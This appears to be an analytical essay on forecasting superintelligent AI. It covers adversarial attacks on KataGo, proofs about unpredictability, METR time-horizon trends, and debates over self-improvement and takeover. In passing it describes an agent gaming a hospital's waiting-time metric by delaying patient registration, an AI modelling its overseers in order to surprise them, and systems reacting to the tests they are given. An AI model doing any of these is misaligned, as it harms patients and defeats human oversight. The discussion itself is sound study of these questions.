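| --- | --- | --- |
| Training from ring positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | a few per cent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

All three defences worked well against existing attacks but much less well against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which humans deal with easily. The defences did make attacks require more resources. One new attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the program with nine rounds of training when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

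These results show that "the more capable agent will win" is a forecast about opponents like those it has already beaten. An opponent who looks for unusual situations can make the more capable agent fail. But people might not have the researchers' advantages against a superintelligence. KataGo didn't change how it played after losing, and the attacker could practise against it for as long as the researchers liked. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019.

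### Handicaps

A prediction about who will win also has to take account of what each side starts with. A chess engine that begins with only its king and pawns will lose to any competent club player who has a full set of pieces, however far ahead it looks. If we treat a handicap as worth h rating points, the stronger player's expected score becomes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − h)/400))

A handicap worth 800 points cancels an 800-point advantage. With a handicap worth 1,200 points, the stronger player's expected score falls to 0.09.

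In Go, the weaker player gets extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Yet one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games, then gave a KataGo bot nine extra stones and won. So even a lead that good play can't overcome may not protect a player with a hidden weakness.

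Some people expect a superintelligence to overpower humanity from a weak position. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares such an AI to a superhuman Go player who beats the best human despite a two-stone handicap. It suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might "eat the stock market" in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. The comparison supports the idea that skill can make up for a lack of resources, but not these particular figures. There is no formula for predicting wars from ratings of skill, and even a superhuman Go player can't overcome a nine-stone handicap by playing well. However, human institutions may have unnoticed weaknesses like those of the Go program KataGo. Estimating how large a handicap an AI could overcome requires knowledge of markets, armies and biology that board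 games can't provide.

### Options nobody listed

A Go player can only place a stone or pass. Outside a board game, people often can't list all of an agent's options, which Arbital calls cognitive uncontainability. Even noughts and crosses has unlisted options if a player may distract or bribe her opponent. In the stronger form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise the agent's solution even if they saw it. Someone from the 11th century couldn't tell from an air conditioner's blueprint that it would cool a room, because he wouldn't know the physics behind it.

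Extra options usually make a capable agent more likely to get what it wants. Suppose a safe has a random 20-digit code. An agent that tries a billion codes a second needs about 3,200 years to try them all, and intelligence doesn't help, because a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. If guessing were the only option, people could predict that the agent would fail. But an agent with a telephone could ring the owner, claim to be from the security company and ask for the code.

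The extra options also make it harder to predict what else will happen. In chess, the only results are a win, a loss and a draw, and a player's goal covers all three. Suppose instead that a hospital asks an agent to reduce its recorded waiting times. We can predict that the recorded times will fall without knowing whether the agent will improve the rota or delay registering patients until a bed is free. Whether patients are better off depends on which it does. In Vingean uncertainty, the "result" that people can predict is only the part of the outcome that the agent's goal covers. Everything else depends on actions they can't foresee. Yampolskiy (2019) similarly writes in *Unpredictability of AI* that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state, and that the great majority are undesirable and unsafe.

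Physics does set some limits. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who thinks people can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI by working out what the laws of physics exclude. But these limits leave a wide range of possibilities, including a machine that kills everyone and one that cures every disease.

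### The result depends on the goal

All these forecasts assume that the observer knows what the agent wants. If the chess champion is playing her six-year-old son and wants him to win, the Elo formula still gives her a 99 per cent chance of winning, though she will almost certainly lose. Suppose the club player is 90 per cent sure that the champion is trying to beat him, and thinks that if she isn't, she will lose on purpose. He should then give her about an 89 per cent chance of winning, and his uncertainty about the result rises from 0.08 bits to about 0.5.

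The champion's goal affects the result more than a beginner's would, because she can bring about whichever result she wants, while a beginner who tries to win against another beginner may well lose. Her skill doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from not knowing her goal.

Nick Bostrom thinks the goal needn't be completely unknown. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he argues that people will create the first superintelligence and should be able to influence its values. If so, a fairly small number of hypotheses about its makers' values could cover most of the likely futures. This depends on the makers succeeding at alignment. If they fail, forecasters can still use instrumental convergence, but it supports much weaker predictions than a known goal does.

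### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short enough to set out in full:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
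3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The first line of the proof has to mean all of the system's decisions. A chess player who could predict 39 of the champion's 40 moves might still lose because of the fortieth, so predicting most moves doesn't make her the champion's equal. The proof therefore rules out perfect prediction but allows a great deal of imperfect prediction, including predicting one important decision every time, such as whether the system will shut down when told to.

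Someone who can predict Deep Blue's move in any chess position can play as well as it does by making the moves she predicts. In other fields, predicting an agent's action doesn't always give someone the agent's skill. If the owner of a trading program tells a man that it will sell its shares at noon, he can copy that sale. But he can't use the program's skill to choose his other trades, because he doesn't know what it would do with his shares or his information.

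The third step is the weakest. A clerk who runs a second copy of a chess program can know each of its moves in advance without knowing how to play chess. The Go attacker is a real but less exact example, since it used KataGo's network to anticipate KataGo's moves and still played worse than an amateur. Yampolskiy could answer that the clerk isn't making the prediction on his own, and that the clerk and his copy together do play as well as the program. But then the proof shows only that no unaided person can predict every decision of a superintelligence, which is true but follows almost immediately from the definition. It leaves open how much people could predict with the help of other machines, although running a copy of a superintelligence to see what it does could be as dangerous as running the original.

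Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than guess at random, but he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which doesn't follow from his proof. Nobody can predict which ball a lottery machine will release, but everyone knows it will be one of the balls in the drum. Similarly, engineers might be able to guarantee that a system never does certain things without being able to predict what it will do. Such a guarantee would be much harder to give for an agent that can use the internet than for a lottery machine, because of what the agent can reach and not because it is smarter than the engineers.

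### Why no method works for every program

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "fire" at some point. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would finish, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way. A perfect checker for whether a program will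 ever print "fire" can't exist either, because it could be used to determine whether any program finishes. A programmer could suppress the program's output, add an instruction to print "fire" when it finishes, and run the "fire" checker on the modified program.

This means that for every checker there is some program it gets wrong, but there need not be one program that every checker gets wrong. Similarly, every doctor may have some patient she can't diagnose, even if some other doctor can. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "fire". Yampolskiy quotes two researchers who say that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. No method can do this for every algorithm, but it can be done for many particular ones.

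Rice's theorem applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, yet companies rely on payroll software. Programmers avoid many of the hard cases by writing programs that they can check, for example by limiting how many times a loop can repeat. A more practical obstacle with language models is the number of possible inputs. If a model accepts messages of 1,000 characters and each character can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 possible messages, which is too many to test even if the model always finishes its answer within a minute.

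Stephen Wolfram claims that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied such programs in the form of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that the large-scale behaviour of some of them was predictable even though the details were not. A forecaster might likewise predict something important about an AI system without being able to predict each step it takes.

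### How complex a predictor has to be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a simple program could predict everything well. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It has learned to predict the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so his results don't depend on limits on any of these.

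He first showed that every predictor fails on some sequence. One way to build such a sequence is to make each digit the opposite of what the predictor will guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, which makes the second digit 0, and so on. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a simple pattern on which this predictor gets every digit wrong. A similar method produces sequences on which predictors that choose at random do no better than a coin toss.

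The second result uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. We write K(p) for the complexity of a predictor p. A program can generate the sequence that defeats p by running p and reversing each guess, so the complexity of that sequence is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity greater than n. Therefore:

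n < K(p) + c

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be roughly that complex itself, so nobody can write a short program that forecasts every complicated system. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors above a moderate level of complexity.

Two other results in the same paper show why people might still be able to predict a superintelligence. First, for every sequence a program can generate, there is a correct predictor that need not be much more complex than the sequence. Second, a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with only 0s, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. A superintelligence could therefore be far more complex than the people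 watching it and still do some things that they can easily predict.

Legg's definition of learning allows a predictor any finite number of mistakes before it gets things right, but if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, one mistake might be too many. The sequences that defeat a predictor come from a program that simulates the predictor. This is also worrying, because an AI system that could model its overseers well enough, and had a reason to surprise them, might do something similar.

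### Players who predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, studied what happens when two players try to predict each other. In their example, the players, here called Ann and Bob, each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. Ann wants the pennies to match and Bob wants them to differ. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, she buys him a Coke, and if Ann shows tails and Bob shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

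Suppose first that they care only about today's game. If Ann predicts that Bob will play tails, she will play tails too. But if Bob is good at predicting her, he will expect this and play heads, so her prediction was wrong. No pair of confident predictions can both be right. They could avoid this if one of them chose at random and the other knew the odds. But a rational player chooses at random only if both options seem exactly equally good. If Bob thinks there is a 12.7 per cent chance that Ann will play heads, his tastes would have to satisfy this equation, where u is how much he values each result:

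0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink Coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milkshake)

His tastes could take any value within a continuous range, so the chance that they balance exactly is zero, like the chance of a dart landing on one exact point. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

Foster and Young prove that a similar result holds when the players care about future games, whatever method they use to learn. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to the published abstract, the predicted odds of an action will differ substantially from the true odds "a positive fraction of the time". This can happen even if neither player is smarter than the other. They fail because each reacts to what the other is likely to do, and because their interests conflict. Two drivers who only want to avoid a collision can learn to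 predict each other, because once each expects the other to keep left, both have a reason to keep left.

The players' ignorance of each other's tastes matters too. If the prize is always a dollar, and each knows that the other simply wants more money, they can work out that each should play heads half the time, so both know the odds even though neither can predict the next penny. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier found that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some chance, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. John Nachbar argued that players will find this condition very hard to meet.

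Even when the players can't predict each other, an observer may notice regularities. Foster and Young point out that in some versions of the game, the share of days on which each player shows heads settles towards a stable figure. The theorem also covers only players who learn from each other's past actions. An AI system's developers can examine how they trained it and run copies of it in situations they choose, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. This gives them more evidence than Ann and Bob have, though a system that knew about the tests could react to them, which KataGo could not.

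## Forecasting capabilities from trends

People can infer something about what a superintelligence would do from goals or chess ratings, but not whether anyone will soon build one. To forecast that, they mostly pick a measure of what AI systems can do, fit a line to past results and extend it. Parents who mark a child's height on a door frame can predict next year's mark in the same way. The method fails if the line is extended too far. A boy who is 140 centimetres tall at ten and growing six centimetres a year would be predicted to reach 3.2 metres at forty.

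### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed it with their colleagues at METR because nobody was sure what scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, meant in the real world. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, analysts fit a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. The curve can be written as:

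p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a b of about 0.8. GPT-5 should then succeed at about 98 per cent of one-minute tasks and 23 per cent of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI itself may work for only a few minutes.

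The 2025 paper put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the tasks in January 2026 and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for the period since 2024. To extend either trend, a forecaster uses this formula, where H₀ is today's horizon, d is the number of days ahead and D is the doubling time:

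H = H₀ × 2^(d/D)

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach about 206 hours, or five working weeks, a year later. If it doubles every 196 days, it would reach about 44 hours, or just over one working week. After two years, the horizons would be about 3,500 hours and 160 hours. A frightened forecaster and a calm one can therefore both cite METR while their two-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than twenty.

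### Running out of long tasks

METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the tracker could show that a model had reached that level but not reliably how far it exceeded it. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

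When there are few long tasks, one or two extra successes can noticeably raise a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of a version of METR's chart that had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered. Most were hacking contests or machine-learning exercises, and the critic points out that AI companies deliberately train their models for such work. This training can make the chart a poor guide to other kinds of task, even if the companies aren't trying to improve their position on it.

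Statisticians have also questioned the scale of METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, so the best models had only recently passed 30 minutes. The small rise in difficulty below that point may explain some of the fast growth since 2024.

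In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested another weakness, the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Errors in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This makes sense because if people were twice as fast as METR thought at every task, every model's horizon would halve and the slope would stay the same. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts a forecast by about three and a half months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

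On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Companies can easily reward a model for code that runs, but rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder when nobody will know for a year whether it was good.

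### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Naam mentions a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year would be three doublings, or one every four months, which is between the doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

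Scores on single tests can be much less steady. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments in which players have to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Under standard conditions, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that helped it manage its memory, so such software can affect scores as much as months of progress.

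Researchers argued about such jumps earlier in the decade. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones had. On arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then shot up. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, a trend would give no warning of them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the method of scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰:

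| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on the individual digits of an arithmetic answer can improve steadily even when its ability to get the whole answer right seems to appear suddenly. Forecasters can use the steady improvement to anticipate the jump, provided they know which smaller skill to track. The jump is still real, because a task such as a break-in that takes ten correct steps also fails if one step is wrong.

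The ARC-AGI-3 scores look more regular when expressed as odds, the ratio of success to failure. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds rose from about 1:199 in March to 1:2.3 in July and 1.7:1 in September, roughly tripling each month in both periods. But three points from different companies' models are weak evidence of a trend, and a forecaster in March had only the first.

### Benchmarks and real work

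Naam argues that people who extrapolate benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. His evidence comes from tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI agents. He finds that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was expected, because METR times generally skilled people and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, but a tenfold difference would not explain all of it.

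He also thinks the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates of its agents in March and October:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can fit the time-horizon curve to these figures by taking 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths. Over seven months, the 50 per cent horizon then rises from about 55 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes, a factor of 2.6. METR's slower trend would predict a factor of about two, and its faster trend about five. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. This calculation is rough, especially for 80 per cent, where the tasks would be much shorter than any in the table. But it suggests that the agents got much better at occasionally finishing long tasks and only slightly better at reliably finishing short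 ones, which may explain why Naam, who looks at 80 per cent, sees so little progress.

OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. The results also depended a lot on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

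The same model can have different horizons under different test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without writing out their reasoning first. Under this condition, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019.

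### Whether the trend is speeding up

A change in the rate of progress would make any long forecast wrong. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes recent growth to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and argues that this training can't keep expanding so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the faster growth may be a one-time effect that brings the older trend forward by less than a year.

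The newest evidence instead points to faster progress at Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

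Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, partly because the index uses easily checked tasks and the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Outsiders also can't check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

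People can also draw different lines through the published points. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from only the models Anthropic has released could fit a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in speed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

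A forecast from a trend depends on whether a recent acceleration is a one-off jump or a lasting change in the rate. Suppose an index that normally rises 15 points a year has risen 29 in the past year. If the extra 14 points were a one-off jump, the index will rise another 30 in the next two years, but if the rate has changed, it will rise 58. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the coming twelve months, though it isn't confident about that.

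### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 2026 score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, to be 14 per cent. AI systems reached 33 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is well above that range.

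Alexander accuses Pinker of repeatedly underestimating AI. By his account, this began in 2019, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-2 and Pinker found further gains in intelligence implausible. In 2022 the two argued about failures such as GPT-3's trouble adding one trophy to two on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could add the trophies correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AIs at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

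The trophy prediction was clearly wrong. The last remark is harder to grade, because a model can improve a great deal without improving exponentially, and whether the improvement is exponential depends on the measure. Alexander also chose the examples to win an argument.

Forecasts of dates have more often been too early. *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote, appeared in April 2025. Its forecasters later judged that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and then at about 75 per cent. If the whole scenario were delayed in proportion, an event it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029 at 65 per cent of the pace, or around December 2028 at 75 per cent. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, also moved their dates for general AI later. In July 2026 they expected a weak version in August 2028 and a fuller one in October 2032.

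Forecasters can make both errors at once. They may have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and overestimated how well a model with a given score would perform at work, as Naam's data suggest. Anyone who judges progress by scores alone will then think the forecasters were too cautious.

Some people also judged past forecasts too soon. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, a reader of tdo's post called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year, and couldn't see how any model would get there in time. On the chart Naam uses, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was too early by only a few months. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", according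 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In his open letter, which Alexander quotes, Pinker makes a more basic objection to these forecasts. He says that doomsayers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. If so, a graph of "intelligence" doesn't measure any particular thing, and nobody can extend its line to predict what a superintelligence could do.

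Alexander replies that scores on different tasks are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call g, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He recalls a joke paper from 2017 which argued that machines can never be larger than people because size is not one thing (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

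Hanania suggests that arguments about g have primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that includes other species and machines. That may explain why some people find the idea natural, but it doesn't show that the scale is useless.

The correlations are weaker evidence of a general factor than they seem, because AI companies improve many things at once. Across children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Translation and programming scores may likewise rise together only because each new model has more data, more computing power and better training. This may not matter to a forecaster, who can extend the trend without believing in a general factor. But the forecast fails if companies start to improve some abilities much faster than others.

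There are signs that AI skills have developed unevenly. AI performance on METR's judgment tasks lags behind its performance on coding tasks. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Alexander accepts that AI is uneven, but expects that if it keeps improving, it will eventually beat people even at the things it is relatively bad at. That could take a long time. Suppose a system is at an eighth of the human standard in two skills. If one skill doubles every year and the other grows by 10 per cent a year, the first reaches the human standard in three years and the second in about 22.

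### Limits to self-improvement

Pinker also argues that intelligence is limited by knowledge of the world, which a system can get only through observation and experiment. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more formal version of this argument against the intelligence explosion. He starts from a formula of Bostrom's, in which I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve:

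dI/dt = O / R

If a more intelligent system puts more effort into improving itself and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would raise R. Suppose intelligence (I) starts at 1 and effort (O) always equals I. If R stays at 1, intelligence reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If R is 1 + I, it reaches only about 9 and grows almost in a straight line. An explosion is therefore possible under the formula, but not inevitable.

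Benthall then asks how hard it would be for a system to get better at prediction by changing only itself. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior beliefs, the ones it holds before seeing any evidence, because it would need evidence to do that. And it can't gather new data without interacting with the world. A weather forecaster, for example, can recheck her calculations, but she needs a newer satellite picture to make a much better forecast.

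He concludes that concern about an intelligence explosion is misplaced, but he admits that his argument isn't decisive. A limit constrains only a system that is close to it, and today's systems may be far from theirs. Some fields also need little new data. A Go program that knows the rules can improve by playing against itself, and a mathematician can find a proof without running an experiment. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. If the proof is right, it required no new observations of the world.

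More importantly, unlike an AI locked in Benthall's room, real AI systems keep getting more chips and data from companies, and human researchers still direct the work. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came mostly from AI acting as an assistant, so it isn't an example of a system improving itself alone, or evidence that one could.

### From intelligence to power

Dwarkesh questions whether greater intelligence implies greater danger. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, until somebody pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Someone who switches between this meaning and skill with abstract ideas can see that AI is getting better at mathematics and conclude that it is getting better at taking over.

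Benchmarks measure something closer to skill with abstract ideas. Dwarkesh thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they reward clever strategy and leave out authority and trust. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper. Trevithick gained no power from his engine, but Britain had many people like him, who together helped it build an empire.

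This example is less reassuring about AI than about human inventors. One reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned. A company could run a million copies of an AI as inventive as Trevithick, and whoever controlled them might gain the power that Trevithick never had. That could be the company, a government or the copies themselves, and we can't tell which from a benchmark score.

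### What capability forecasts add to the case for fear

Capability forecasts are why some people attach a date to their fear. Mother Jones reports that the most extreme fears used to be about a time perhaps a decade away, but in late 2026 were about the next few years. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". People who become more afraid when they read such data are reacting to facts about machines rather than projecting, though they may be misreading those facts.

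This kind of forecast describes what a system could do. Cotra also expects the resulting systems to be able to overpower human civilisation very easily. Whether they would depends on their goals and on how people deploy them, which the time horizon does not measure.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will be capable of disempowering humanity by 2035, and a 10 per cent chance that it would do so if it could. She should put the risk at 4 per cent. If new data on time horizons raise the first figure to 80 per cent, the risk doubles to 8 per cent. If better alignment then cuts the second figure to 1 per cent, the risk falls to 0.8 per cent, even though AI is advancing faster than she expected. But the two figures aren't independent, because faster progress leaves less time for work on alignment.
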